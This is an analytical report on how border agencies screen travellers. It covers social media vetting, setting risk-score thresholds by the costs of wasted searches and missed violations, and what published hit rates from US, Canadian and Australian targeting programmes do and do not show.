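DHS began its main trials of social media screening after the San Bernardino attack of December 2015, when senators pressed it to check social media for links to terrorism. DHS OIG's *DHS' Pilots for Social Media Screening Need Increased Rigor* (2017) reviewed the trials. In one pilot, refugee applicants volunteered their usernames and USCIS searched for their accounts with software from the Pentagon's research agency. The accounts it found did not always belong to the applicants, so officers had to check them by hand. USCIS decided that the tool was not viable and that manual review was better at identifying accounts.

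USCIS had never set a success rate for the tool to meet. In another pilot, it counted how many people had confirmed accounts but had not decided what number would be a good result. ICE had chosen measures for its own pilot but had no plan for using them to judge whether the pilot worked. DHS OIG warned that DHS was planning to base department-wide screening on these pilots.

DHS accepted the recommendation to set measurable goals and pointed out that neither government nor industry could screen social media on a large scale when the work began. That is a fair defence of the early results, but not of the failure to define success. The inspectors did not study CBP's passenger targeting, and the software is now about ten years old, so their report is better evidence of poor testing than of what current tools can do.

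Visa screening offers more direct evidence of usefulness. Since 2019, the State Department has required almost all visa applicants to list the social media accounts they used in the previous five years. The National Counterterrorism Center later assessed its use of these identifiers and found "very little impact" on the accuracy of the screening systems, according to documents published in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *State Department Rule Requiring Visa Applicants to Register Their Social Media Handles*. In an April 2021 e-mail, an intelligence official worried that this wording would reflect badly on the identifiers' usefulness, and colleagues discussed rewriting it. Another released e-mail contains the judgement that the identifiers "add no value", as quoted in Just Security's *The Government’s Unexplained Reversal on Social Media Disclosure Requirements* (2026).

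The Knight First Amendment Institute, which campaigns and litigates for free speech, concludes that the visa policy is "totally ineffective". The released findings don't quite support that, because a rule with little effect on average could still help in a few cases. They are still damaging, because they come from an agency that used the data and whose colleagues had reason to want a better result. The findings concern accounts that applicants declared, so they don't show whether a purchased tool helps a targeting officer resolve an individual flag.

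In internal documents including its *Information Issue Paper* (2016), CBP argued that terrorist groups recruit and communicate on social media, and that officers may find details there that no other source contains. It also argued that an account can help distinguish two people with similar names, which benefits innocent travellers. This last argument is the most persuasive. If Ana shares a name and birth date with a wanted woman, ten years of family photographs from Lisbon could quickly clear up the confusion, provided the account is hers.

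CBP also referred to "numerous examples" of incidents that supported its case, but blacked them out before releasing the papers. Some may be convincing, but without a count of the searches that found nothing, they would not show how often the practice works. Doubts about its value extend beyond civil liberties groups. In *The U.S. Should Tread Carefully on Social Media Vetting*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Inserra (2017) expected screening to be of little value and to divert resources from other counterterrorism work.

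### What travellers must declare

CBP can buy data about Ana without asking her, whereas she names a declared account herself on a government form. Declaration should reduce matching errors, and in the worked example it would bring the ratio of 3.8 back towards 5. However, someone with something to hide can leave out the account that would reveal it.

The rules depend on how a person enters the country. This was the position at the start of December 2026.

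| Applicant | Social media requirement |
|---|---|
| Visa-waiver visitor applying for ESTA | Optional question |
| Most visa applicants | Must list accounts used in the past five years |
| Students, H-1B workers, foreign journalists and several other visa groups | Must also set profiles to public |

The State Department extended the public-profile rule to journalists and to certain Canadian and Mexican professionals on 1 October 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *US extends social media screening rules for more visa applicants from today*.

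Ana is Portuguese and travels under the visa waiver, so the optional social media question applies to her. CBP added it in December 2016. In December 2025, CBP's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Revision; Arrival and Departure Record (Form I-94)* (2025) proposed making the question compulsory and having it cover five years of social media. It also proposed collecting old telephone numbers and e-mail addresses and details of family members, "when feasible". The notice lists social media among the new proposals and says that other changes, such as a compulsory selfie, had already been approved under an emergency procedure. Computer Weekly reported, incorrectly, that the White House budget office had already approved the social media plan under that procedure.

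CBP expects about 14.5 million ESTA applications a year. Spending five minutes on each applicant's accounts would occupy roughly 600 full-time staff, so in practice CBP would need software or a rule for choosing whose accounts to read. *Planul lui Trump de a verifica ce au postat viitorii turiști*, a Romanian report by Antena 3 that relays CNN, cites an American hospitality group and a Florida hotel. They said officials had told them that CBP would not analyse every applicant's activity, and that visitors would name their accounts without having to give access to them.

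By May 2026 CBP was considering a narrower version. Matt Davies, an executive director in its Office of Field Operations, described a "waterfall approach" at a travel industry conference, according to Travel Weekly's *U.S. considers revised approach to social media screening of foreign travelers* (2026). Applicants' answers to other questions would determine how much social media information they had to provide. Those answers would work much like a targeting rule, selecting some people for closer attention before they had booked a flight. Davies said CBP was reviewing 2,000 public comments and would publish a second notice, and that any change was unlikely before late 2026.

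CBP proposed a compulsory social media question before, in 2021, but made it optional again in May 2023 after a review by the budget office. The office had also rejected social media questions on 12 immigration forms in 2021 because DHS had not shown that the answers would be useful enough. According to Just Security, the office approved a nearly identical plan for immigration forms in February 2026 without explaining the change. The article's contributor works for the Knight Institute, which is suing for the records. The 2023 outcome is therefore a poor guide to what the office would decide now.

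The second notice had not appeared by 3 December 2026, and CBP's website still described the question as optional (van der Velde, 2026, *The ESTA social media requirement is still a proposal*). Ana could leave it blank, but she could not know how CBP would treat a blank answer. The agency had not explained this when it made its proposal (Thubron, *US to demand five years of social media history from foreign travelers*).

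## What does choosing a probability threshold decide?

A risk score alone does not determine whom officers should search. If a traveller has a 3 per cent chance of carrying something illegal, searching her will probably waste her time but might uncover drugs. By setting a threshold, an agency decides how many wasted searches it will accept for each violation it finds.

An agency can make that decision after the model is trained. *Misaligned by Design* (2025), a paper on incentives in machine learning, describes a common approach in which engineers train a model without considering how serious each kind of error is. That affects only the choice of cutoff. If the agency later changes its view of what a search is worth, it can move the cutoff without retraining the model.

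### Weighing a find against a wasted search

Let B be the value of finding a violation and C the cost of searching an innocent traveller, measured in the same unit. If p is the probability that a traveller is in violation, a search gains B with probability p and costs C with probability 1 − p. It is worth doing when

p × B ≥ (1 − p) × C

Adding p × C to both sides gives p × (B + C) ≥ C, and therefore

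p ≥ C / (B + C)

The right-hand side is the cost-based threshold. If the benefit of a find is 49 times the cost of a wasted search, the threshold is 1/50, or 2 per cent. Only the ratio of B to C matters, so doubling both leaves the threshold unchanged. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) gives the same result in a shorter form. It scales the costs so that a false positive costs c and a miss costs 1 − c, which makes c the best threshold for a calibrated model.

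The economist Charles Manski reached a similar rule for police and security searches in *Search Profiling with Partial Knowledge of Deterrence* (2005). He counts the cost of a search whether or not the person is guilty, and subtracts the cost of punishing offenders from the harm that a search prevents. If searches do not deter anyone, an agency should search a group when its offence rate exceeds the search cost divided by the net harm prevented. This matches the formula above if B is the value of a find minus the search cost.

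C is the harder number to estimate, because the agency pays for the officer's half hour but Ana bears the missed connection and the embarrassment. An agency that counts only its own expense will set a lower threshold than one that also counts the harm to her.

Reversing the formula shows that a threshold of t treats missing an offender as (1 − t)/t times as bad as searching an innocent traveller. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* describes William Blackstone's maxim, that it is better for ten guilty men to go free than for one innocent man to be convicted, as an explicit statement about the relative value of two errors. His ten-to-one ratio gives a conviction threshold of 10/11, or about 91 per cent. A bag search does far less harm than a conviction, so a border threshold of 2 per cent is not absurd, but it reverses Blackstone's preference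 by treating missing an offender as worse than searching an innocent traveller.

### A worked example

In this invented example, 100,000 travellers arrive and 200 of them are in violation. A well-calibrated model sorts them into four groups.

| Score | Travellers | Violators | Violators as a share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 100 | 15 | 15% |
| 5% to 10% | 400 | 28 | 7% |
| 2% to 5% | 1,500 | 45 | 3% |
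| Below 2% | 98,000 | 112 | 0.11% |

The agency can set its threshold at the bottom of any group.

| Threshold | Flags | Hit rate | Innocent people flagged | Share of violators caught | Implied ratio of B to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 15% | 85 | 7.5% | 9 |
| 5% | 500 | 8.6% | 457 | 21.5% | 19 |
| 2% | 2,000 | 4.4% | 1,912 | 44% | 49 |

These figures assume that officers search everyone the system flags and find every violation.

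Lowering the threshold from 5 to 2 per cent raises the number of violators caught from 43 to 88, but it also adds 1,500 flags, of which only 3 per cent are correct. The overall hit rate of 4.4 per cent overstates what the change achieves, because it includes the flags already raised at the 5 per cent threshold, which are more often correct.

The 3 per cent figure is itself an average across the extra group, which contains about 32 innocent people for each violator. Among those who score just above 2 per cent, there are about 49 for each violator. This second figure is the implied ratio, because these are the people an agency would drop if it raised the threshold slightly.

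More than half the violators score below 2 per cent. To catch them, officers would have to search another 98,000 people, or 875 for each additional violator.

To compare the thresholds, multiply the violators caught by B and subtract C for each innocent person flagged. This is a version of what medical researchers call net benefit. With C set at 1, the totals are:

| Value of a find (B) | 10% threshold | 5% threshold | 2% threshold |
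|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 50 | −70 | −1,120 |
| 19 | 200 | 360 | −240 |
| 49 | 650 | 1,650 | 2,400 |

Each probability threshold works best for a particular ratio between the harm of an unnecessary search and the harm of a missed offence. Two agencies that weigh these harms differently could therefore choose different thresholds for the same model and the same passengers without either making a technical mistake.

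Measuring accuracy would not show them which to choose either. Accuracy is the share of people a system classifies correctly, so it gives a missed violator and a needless flag equal weight, which amounts to a threshold of 50 per cent. In the example, a system that flagged nobody would be 99.8 per cent accurate, and one with a 2 per cent threshold would be about 98 per cent accurate. Yet Flores and colleagues found that accuracy was the most common measure in papers at two of the three machine learning conferences they reviewed.

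There is evidence that using probability to choose whom to search can spare many people a search. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* reports that police frisked even the people least likely to carry a weapon more than 40 per cent of the time. By frisking only people with a high probability of carrying one, they could have recovered almost as many weapons with far fewer frisks. Whether border agencies could do as well depends on how well their data predicts what travellers are carrying, and booking records may predict the contents of luggage poorly.

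### When staffing sets the threshold

An agency can avoid choosing B and C by using a capacity-based threshold, which flags the highest-scoring people up to the number its officers can search. Fraiman and Fraiman (2026), in *Imbalanced Classification under Capacity Constraints*, prove that when the number of flags is capped, an agency catches the most violators by flagging the people whose traits are most strongly associated with a violation. If the scores are accurate, these are the people with the highest scores.

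Officers who can search 500 of the 100,000 travellers will use a threshold of 5 per cent. If half the officers are ill, the rest can search 250 people, and the threshold rises to between 5 and 10 per cent. If staffing is normal but only 50,000 travellers arrive, with the same mix of scores, the threshold falls to between 2 and 5 per cent. A traveller who scores 4.9 per cent would not be searched on a normal day but probably would be on the quiet day, although she is no more likely to be smuggling.

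There is a reasonable argument for this. An officer with nothing else to do costs the agency little, so C is lower on a quiet day. But C also includes the burden on the traveller, which is the same, and spare staff don't justify making her miss her train. An agency could calculate both thresholds and use whichever is higher, which would leave some officers idle when nobody else is worth searching. *Partial VOROS* (2025) combines such limits in a method, tested on hospital data, that selects models and thresholds by cost while respecting a minimum hit rate and a maximum number of flags.

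A threshold that flags more people than the agency can search can catch fewer violators than a higher threshold. If the agency sets a 2 per cent threshold but can search only 500 of the 2,000 people it flags, and picks them at random, it will catch about 22 violators. A 5 per cent threshold would catch 43 with the same number of searches. Fraiman and Fraiman include this loss in their measure of performance. Officers could avoid the loss by searching the people with the highest scores first, provided they can see the scores.

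A staffing limit still implies a value judgement. An agency that stops at 500 searches acts as though a find were worth 19 wasted searches, even if its managers have never discussed the ratio. If they think a find is worth more, they have an argument for hiring more officers. The limit can also affect how the model should be trained. Fraiman and Fraiman got better results by training one type of model to account for the limit than by adding a cutoff afterwards, so an agency that trains its model and sets the cutoff separately may miss some violators.

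The calculation also applies, more roughly, to the targeting rules that border agencies use for air passengers. These rules don't produce scores, but an agency can compare a rule's hit rate with C/(B + C) and drop the rule if the rate is lower. If the CBSA published the cutoff for its Traveller Compliance Indicator, outsiders could calculate the implied ratio, provided the tool's scores are probabilities.

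### What breaks the calculation

The cost-based threshold works only if the scores are true probabilities. Suppose a model's scores are two and a half times too high, as in the earlier calibration example. An agency that sets its threshold at 2 per cent intends to accept up to 49 wasted searches for each find, but among travellers who score exactly 2 per cent it is accepting 124. A threshold of 5 per cent would achieve what the agency intended, because a score of 5 per cent from this model means a true probability of 2 per cent. Flores and colleagues cite earlier work showing that finding the best threshold for a badly calibrated model amounts to recalibrating it.

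A good model can go wrong in this way without anyone changing it. If smuggling halves after training, a traveller who scores 2 per cent actually has about a 1 per cent chance of smuggling. A threshold based on search capacity is less vulnerable, because it depends only on the model ranking travellers correctly.

The harm from a wasted search also depends on what the officer does. If a find is worth 100, a question that does 1 unit of harm to an innocent traveller has a threshold of about 1 per cent. A bag search that does 5 units of harm has a threshold of 4.8 per cent, and a strip search that does 100 has one of 50 per cent. The figure for the question is too low, because a question would miss some violations that a search would find. Even so, a score of 2 per cent might justify asking Ana who paid for her ticket, but strip-searching her would require new evidence, such as an answer that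 makes a violation much more likely.

A single threshold also works badly when a score combines different kinds of violation. Assume a wasted search is a loss of 1, finding undeclared food is a gain of 10, and finding heroin is a gain of 1,000. Ana has a 3 per cent chance of carrying food and no chance of carrying heroin. Another passenger has a 0.5 per cent chance of carrying heroin and no chance of carrying food. A threshold of 2 per cent for "any violation" flags Ana and misses the other passenger. Yet searching Ana has an expected gain of 0.3 and an expected loss of 0.97, while searching him has an expected gain of 5 and an expected loss of about 1. An agency should therefore estimate the probability of each kind of violation separately, multiply each probability by the value of that find, and compare the total with the expected loss from a wasted search.

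If preventing a terrorist attack is worth a million wasted searches, the threshold is about one in a million, and officers might have to search nearly everyone. No model trained on a handful of cases can reliably distinguish a chance of one in a million from one in ten million, so the formula offers little guidance, and whoever chooses B can justify almost any number of searches.

One response is to limit the risk to innocent people directly. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* recounts the legal scholar E. K. Cheng's argument that criminal justice should convict as many guilty people as possible without creating an undue risk for the innocent. A border agency could adopt a similar limit and flag no more than 0.5 per cent of innocent travellers. In the worked example, the 5 per cent threshold would meet this limit because it flags 0.46 per cent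 of them, but the 2 per cent threshold would exceed it by flagging 1.9 per cent.

The formula leaves out deterrence as well. Manski shows that it can be right to search a group that offends less and ignore one that offends more. Suppose that each offence does harm worth 100 and each search costs 1. In one group, 0.9 per cent smuggle however many people officers search, so a search prevents harm worth 0.9 on average, less than it costs. In another group, 0.6 per cent smuggle if officers search nobody, and the rate falls steadily to zero as the share searched rises to 100 per cent. Under Manski's equations, if punishment costs nothing, the agency should search one in six people in the second group and nobody in the first. He warns that agencies rarely know how much their searches deter, so they would struggle to apply this result precisely.

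### Travellers who match on every trip

A fixed threshold can flag the same innocent people repeatedly. If Ana flies to Newark every month with the same kind of booking, her score may hardly change, so the system could flag her twelve times a year.

In *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* (2009), William Press studied this kind of repetition and concluded that an agency should screen people in proportion to the square root of their prior probability of being the wrongdoer. Someone nine times as likely as another person to be the wrongdoer would face three times as many checks, as Scientific American's *Math against Profiling* illustrates.

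Press assumes that exactly one person in a population of N is a wrongdoer, and that the agency knows the correct probability pᵢ for each person i. At each check it picks someone at random, choosing person i with probability qᵢ. It keeps no record of whom it has already checked, and a check always exposes the wrongdoer. If person i is the wrongdoer, the agency will need 1/qᵢ checks on average to find them. Averaged over everyone who might be the wrongdoer, the number of checks is

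p₁/q₁ + p₂/q₂ + … + p_N/q_N

If the agency is equally likely to check each person, each qᵢ is 1/N and the total is N. If it checks people in proportion to their risk, each qᵢ equals pᵢ, so every term is 1 and the total is again N. Even with perfect information, profiling in proportion to risk is therefore no faster than picking people at random.

Under the best rule, moving a little screening from one person to another cannot reduce the total. This requires pᵢ/qᵢ² to be the same for everyone, so qᵢ is proportional to √pᵢ. Graduate Descent's *Sqrt-biased sampling* derives this result and extends it to imperfect checks. If a check exposes the wrongdoer only with probability sᵢ, the weight becomes √(pᵢ/sᵢ), so a person whose contraband officers would find one time in four gets twice the weight they would get if officers were certain to find it.

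In a hypothetical group of 100 travellers with one wrongdoer, ten travellers are each nine times as likely to be that person as any of the other 90.

| Method | Share of checks on the ten | Average checks to find the wrongdoer |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally | 10% | 100 |
| In proportion to risk | 50% | 100 |
| In proportion to the square root of risk | 25% | 80 |
| Each person once, riskiest first | The ten come first | 30.5 |

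Checking in proportion to risk devotes half the effort to ten people, at least nine of whom are innocent, and much of that effort goes into rechecking them. The last method is by far the fastest, but it requires a record of whom the agency has checked. In a draft of the paper, Press attributes this method to an omnipotent authoritarian government and contrasts it with checkpoints, which may sample the same person repeatedly.

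In *Enhanced Security Checks at Airports* (2012), the statistician Xiao-Li Meng found two faults in the argument. When an agency can check many people at once, the square-root formula can give someone a probability of being checked above 1. The agency can easily fix this by checking such people every time and sharing out the remaining checks. More seriously, a suicide bomber attacks only once, so the agency should minimise his chance of getting through on that occasion, not the average time to catch him. In Meng's example, an agency can check 220 of 880 people. The attacker escapes 75 per cent of the time if the agency picks at random, 33.75 per cent under the square-root rule, and 15 per cent if it checks the people with the highest probabilities of being the attacker.

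Meng is right about a bomb on today's flight. Press's model is closer to the case of a smuggler who travels repeatedly, but border agencies keep records, so they need not treat each check as the first. Suppose Ana scores 3 per cent and officers search her with a method that finds 90 per cent of contraband. If smugglers carry something on every trip, a clean search cuts her score to about 0.3 per cent, well below a 2 per cent threshold. If people smuggle on some trips and not others, a clean search lowers the probability for her next trip much less. The best way to treat repeat travellers is therefore to record clean searches and lower their scores by more when the violation is more habitual. The square-root rule is a fallback for checkpoints that cannot do this.

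In *Racial profiling to limit terror attacks is fundamentally flawed* (2010), Press himself recommends uniform random checks instead of any profiling, because they deter people, are easy to run and do not depend on correct assumptions about who is dangerous. Meng partly supports this, finding that the best rule for preventing escapes approaches uniform sampling as the number of rounds grows. For a single flight, though, random checks are much worse than score-based ones if the scores are any good. Press's recommendation is therefore strongest where an agency has little reason to trust its scores.

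### How many false positives would people accept?

This arithmetic does not determine the value of C, but an agency might ask the public what it should be. Wernick, Medlar and colleagues surveyed 1,550 Finnish adults in April 2023 for *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025). A market research company drew a nationally representative sample from its internet panel, and the researchers randomly assigned respondents to questions about air or sea travel.

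Each respondent read a scenario in which a computer screened 200 passengers before departure. The number of false alarms varied from 1 to 30 and the number of real criminal threats from 0 to 4. Police examined the personal information of everyone the system flagged, and the innocent passengers then boarded without knowing about it. Respondents chose whether to prioritise identifying criminals, even if this meant more false alarms, or protecting innocent people's privacy, even if this meant fewer alerts about criminals.

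The researchers converted each answer into a range. Someone who saw 10 false alarms and chose security would accept more than 10, and someone who chose privacy would accept fewer. The researchers then used these ranges to estimate statistically how many false alarms people would accept.

| Travel | Acceptable false positives per 200 passengers | 95% confidence interval | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air | 25.8 | 23.2 to 28.5 | 12.9% |
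| Sea | 22.1 | 19.6 to 24.6 | 11.1% |

The paper's introduction gives 9.7 per cent for sea, which is the estimate for men only, and 14.7 per cent for air, which is the estimate for women only. Women accepted about 29 per cent more false positives than men in both settings.

At 12.9 per cent, an agency could flag 12,900 innocent people among 100,000 travellers, almost seven times as many as the 2 per cent threshold flags in the worked example. But respondents were judging a file check that the passenger never notices, so the result is weak evidence of how many people they would let officers question or search. Wernick and colleagues also doubt that the European system could handle that rate, which they calculate would require about 140,000 manual checks a day.

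Finns have unusually high trust in their police, and the researchers acknowledge that the answers might differ elsewhere. They add that respondents may have thought of false alarms as something that happens to other people. In the scenario, police always recognised an innocent passenger after examining the file, and there was no mention of criminals whom the system had missed. The estimates are near the top of the range of false alarms shown to respondents, so they depend partly on the statistical model's assumptions about people who would accept more than that.

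The survey is least helpful on the ratio of B to C. Respondents accepted about as many false alarms whether the system had found four criminals or none. They may have a general preference for security, or they may not have considered what was gained in return for the false alarms. An agency could not use their answers to choose between ratios of 19 and 49. It would have to ask people how many searches of innocent travellers they would accept to find one more violator, and specify the type of search and the type of violation.

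## Who sets the thresholds in practice, and what hit rates follow?

Staff at U.S. Customs and Border Protection (2004) exchanged e-mails with the subject line "Threshold Numbers Through 8/31/04 by POE". POE stands for port of entry, which suggests that each American airport may have had its own cut-off for flagging passengers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, later obtained the e-mails under freedom of information law, with names and many passages blacked out.

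The sender described the attached spreadsheet as a breakdown, by port, of every time a rule had fired, so its numbers were counts, not cut-offs. It left out rules that would not produce a lookout, which is an alert to officers about a particular traveller. A high number for Miami would therefore mean that many passengers bound for Miami had matched a rule. It would not measure how strict Miami's officers were.

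A colleague who forwarded the spreadsheet commented, "Not a very good percentage for secondary inspection results." This most likely means that officers had searched many flagged passengers and found little, but it could also mean that ports had recorded results for too few of the passengers they inspected. Without the spreadsheet, it is impossible to tell which was meant or to give a hit rate.

### Headquarters wrote the American rules

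A memo of 19 July 2004 shows that CBP headquarters was in charge. Its National Targeting and Security office told the directors of field operations that it had consulted the agency's anti-terrorism and intelligence offices and built a new module for "automated threshold targeting" of all inbound air passengers. Headquarters would introduce the module in phases, train the staff and tell each field office when its airports would get it. The spreadsheet ran to the end of August, so it probably covers at most the module's first six weeks, when a poor yield would not be surprising.

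The module came with eight "initial threshold rules", all blacked out. A later CBP document describes the same program as using scenario-based rules written by subject matter experts, so "threshold" seems to have meant a set of targeting rules in this system. A rule could still have contained its own cut-off. For example, it might have flagged anyone who showed at least three of five traits, which would be a threshold but not a probability.

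These papers are also relevant to the old dispute over whether the Automated Targeting System (ATS) scored travellers. Another release by the U.S. Department of Homeland Security (2007) contains an April 2007 letter from CBP to Congressman Rush Holt, one of whose constituents had asked to see his ATS score. CBP replied that it did not give individuals a score, and DHS published its own denial in a privacy assessment four months later. The 2004 memo suggests that the passenger module already used rules when the public first heard of it.

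One e-mail in the first release does mention a setting that users could change. "It depends on the match level that is user adjustable," an official wrote, and another wrote that they needed to discuss the setting and run a test before making a major change. The setting probably controlled how alike two names had to be to count as a match, because the surrounding messages are about matching and a November 2004 presentation lists three software packages that ATS used to compare names with watchlists.

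Name-matching software typically uses a similarity score. Suppose it rates "Catherine Smyth" and "Katherine Smith" as 85 per cent alike. If Katherine is on a watchlist, the software flags Catherine at a match level of 80 but not at 90. As with a risk threshold, raising the level flags fewer innocent namesakes but misses more suspects. The 85 per cent measures only how similar the spellings are, and the chance that Catherine is the listed woman could be far lower. It is also unclear from the e-mails whether the "user" was any officer at a desk or an administrator.

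### Who decides elsewhere

Other agencies also write their rules centrally. When the European Commission visited Canberra in August 2019 to review Australia's use of European booking data, it found that data scientists and a traveller profiling team in the Department of Home Affairs wrote the profiles. In the EU, according to Kuşkonmaz, each country's Passenger Information Unit creates the criteria and applies them.

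| System | Who writes the rules | Who reviews a match |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2004 | CBP headquarters | Officers at the national centre and the ports |
| Canada | Analysts at the National Targeting Centre | Targeting officers at the same centre |
| Australia, 2019 | Central teams in the Department of Home Affairs | The National Border Targeting Centre |
| EU states | The national Passenger Information Unit | Staff of the same unit |

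Those accounts describe rules, not a probability that an officer can adjust or a cut-off that a software vendor set and the agency left unchanged. Canada's Traveller Compliance Indicator is the tool in this report most likely to have a true cut-off, but the CBSA has not explained who chose it.

Canadian officers who pick passengers from a flight list by judgement probably have the most freedom. NSIRA found that the CBSA had no written strategies for this work. Each officer must have some idea of how suspicious a booking has to look before it deserves an hour of attention, but that standard is unwritten, so a supervisor could not tell whether two officers on the same shift were applying the same one.

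Local officers can also change the effect of a central rule without editing it. Suppose a headquarters rule flags 40 passengers a day at Newark and 40 at Miami, but Newark has only enough staff to search 10 while Miami can search all 40. Officers in Newark must choose which 10 to search by some standard of their own. Headquarters could use a count of fired rules by port, like the one in the 2004 spreadsheet, to see where this was likely to happen.

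### Success stories without a total

In January 2005, an official at CBP's National Targeting Center asked for a weekly extract of the passenger data on the system's opening screen. Managers wanted to know how many matches were true, how many were false, and how many officers at the first desk had confirmed. Staff had tried to collect the figures with a manual query and now needed the technical department's help. The centre therefore had no routine way of counting false matches half a year after the new module was announced. CBP blacked out the type of match, so the request may have concerned only watchlist matches.

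In November 2006, DHS told the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that system limitations and unreliable data still made it hard to evaluate a CBP programme at foreign airports. The computers did not reliably record where passengers had boarded or changed planes. DHS expected new software to fix this by June 2007.

CBP did offer a list of 14 "PNR Success Stories" from 2006 and 2007. Some are impressive. At John F. Kennedy Airport in New York, the officer at the first desk admitted a returning American citizen whom ATS had helped to identify as high-risk from his booking data. Officers then searched his bags in secondary inspection and found almost 2.4 kilograms of heroin.

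Other cases on the list are weaker evidence of prediction. In April 2007 the FBI told CBP about three travellers with links to terrorism, and CBP used its booking data to find their records. The data was useful, but the FBI had already identified the travellers. The list also includes, alongside heroin smugglers, a man whom officers refused entry because they concluded that he was coming to get his daughter an American passport.

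The 14 successes on the list show that the system can find smugglers, but the list does not give the number of searches. Without that number, readers cannot judge how well the system works, because 14 successes would be a far better result from 50 searches than from 500,000.

### Canadian results

Canada has published better figures. For its 2022 review, NSIRA examined the results of 12 scenarios over the two years from April 2019. The CBSA chose three and NSIRA chose the other nine to get a varied sample, so the results may not be typical of all scenarios.

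The CBSA calls a target "resultant" if the secondary inspection ends in enforcement action or useful intelligence.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Matched passengers who became resultant targets | Under 5% in many scenarios, 16% in the best one |
| Targets that were resultant | 25% on average, from 4.8% to 72.7% |
| Scenarios with at least one result in two years | 9 of 12 |

In the remaining three scenarios, either no passenger matched or officers issued no targets. These results don't show whether the scenarios were sound, because a sensible rule for catching a rare kind of terrorist and a useless rule could both find nobody for years.

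The first two lines of the table describe the same programme, but their rates differ so much because they are calculated from different totals. At the 15 per cent targeting rate that NSIRA reported, 1,000 passengers selected for a full assessment would produce 150 targets, about 38 of them resultant. That is about one in four targets, but fewer than one in 25 of the passengers selected.

NSIRA points out that a resultant inspection does not necessarily confirm that anyone broke a rule, so calling these travellers violators would be an exaggeration. The CBSA also counts "indirect" results, in which officers find a different problem from the one they were looking for. NSIRA found that many of the scenarios produced such results.

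The scenarios also matched far fewer travellers, and produced a lower share of resultant targets, from one year to the next. The CBSA blamed the pandemic, which had disrupted travel patterns. That explanation is reasonable, but it also means an agency cannot rely on last year's hit rate. Four of the 12 scenarios were based on information more than five years old.

The scenario with the 16 per cent yield was the only one whose paperwork justified every indicator. NSIRA takes this as a sign that good evidence matters. One scenario is weak evidence, but the reasoning is sound. Any four arrested couriers will fall within some age range, so an analyst can always write a rule that covers them, but that rule may fit no other couriers. In 11 of the 12 scenarios, the files were not detailed enough to show how many cases the pattern was based on.

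The Canada Border Services Agency's *Evaluation of travellers processing through a GBA+ lens*, an internal study of how border checks affect different groups, has more recent and more detailed tables of targets, examinations and results, up to the financial year 2019–20. The agency blacked out almost every number before publishing it. The text still gives one figure, a resultant rate of less than 1 per cent for citizens of one unnamed country between 2018–19 and 2020–21. Even under the CBSA's generous definition, more than 99 in 100 inspections of these travellers apparently led to nothing.

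In that study, the CBSA counts targets and examinations separately because officers do not necessarily examine everyone they are told to. If a centre issues 100 targets, officers examine 80 people and 20 of the examinations are resultant, the rate is 20 per cent of targets or 25 per cent of examinations. The agency adds that resultant rates are an imperfect measure of risk. Its study did not look at the value or quantity of what officers seized, so a suitcase of heroin and an undeclared bottle of wine would count equally.

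### Why a reviewed flag is not a find

Agencies sometimes report how many automatic matches staff keep after review, a figure that is easily mistaken for a hit rate. In 2015, for example, during its response to Ebola, Australia used booking data to identify people who had left the country and were returning from regions that the World Health Organization considered high-risk. According to the European Commission, the profile matched 2,464 passengers, and staff referred 1,434 of them (58 per cent) for a health assessment at the airport.

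The referral rate is almost four times the Canadian one, although a referral meant only that a passenger seemed to have been somewhere dangerous. Officers could check a passenger's travel history, but only a medical assessment could begin to establish whether the passenger was infected.

The same is true of smuggling. A targeting officer who reviews Ana's file can confirm that she booked four days before departure and that her brother paid, or discover that the software has confused her with another passenger. But no database records what is in her suitcase. If the officer passes her on, they have checked the facts behind the flag but are still guessing that she has committed a violation.

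It would be equally wrong to treat every dropped flag as a false positive. Suppose officers pass on a share r of all flags, the hit rate among those is h, and a share m of the people they drop are in violation. The true hit rate of the software's flags is then

r × h + (1 − r) × m

An agency can measure r and h from its own records, but not m, because it has not searched the people it dropped. The table below uses the Canadian figures of 15 and 25 per cent and generously assumes that every resultant target is a violator.

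| Violators among dropped flags (m) | Caught per 1,000 flags | Missed per 1,000 flags | True hit rate of the flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38 | 0 | 3.8% |
| 1% | 38 | 9 | 4.6% |
| 5% | 38 | 43 | 8.0% |

If 5 per cent of the dropped passengers were in violation, the reviewers would let through more violators than the searches caught. The published results would be the same in all three cases. To find out which case applied, an agency would have to search a random sample of the passengers its reviewers had dropped.

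Even a successful search may not settle whether a traveller has done anything wrong. Several people on CBP's list withdrew their applications to enter the United States and flew home. No court examined the suspicions against them, so an outsider who counts such cases as correct flags is relying on the officers' judgement.

### Random searches as the baseline

Whether a resultant rate of 25 per cent is good depends on how often officers would find something if they picked passengers at random. The CBSA cannot make this comparison because, NSIRA found, it does not track the results of random referrals. It also does not track cases in which a passenger it had not targeted turned out to have broken the rules. Canada's Auditor General had discussed the need for such a baseline in 2007, some 15 years before NSIRA's review.

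The figures below show how much the missing number matters. Lift is the targeted hit rate divided by the random hit rate.

| Resultant rate of random inspections | Resultant rate of targets | Lift |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25% | 25 |
| 5% | 25% | 5 |
| 20% | 25% | 1.25 |

In the first case, targeting is extremely effective. In the last, the CBSA could stop using scenarios, database searches and reviews, inspect passengers at random, and still find four-fifths as much per inspection. A random rate of 20 per cent is unlikely, but 5 per cent is not absurd when "resultant" includes every sort of minor irregularity. On one flight to Sydney, discussed below, 6.5 per cent of all passengers had undeclared items that broke biosecurity rules.

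Comparing hit rates for targeted and randomly selected passengers is fair only if a computer makes the random selection. An officer told to "pick anyone" will tend to avoid the elderly couple and stop the nervous student. Officers must also search both groups equally thoroughly. Targeted passengers may get two hours of questions and a full bag search, and if random passengers get only five minutes, their hit rate will be lower. Both groups must also come from the same flights and season, and the agency must define a hit the same way for each.

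Such a test needs relatively few inspections when violations are common. If 2 per cent of random inspections were resultant, 1,000 inspections would produce about 20 results. The agency could then put the true rate between roughly 1.2 and 3.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, which is precise enough to distinguish a lift of 10 from a lift of 2.

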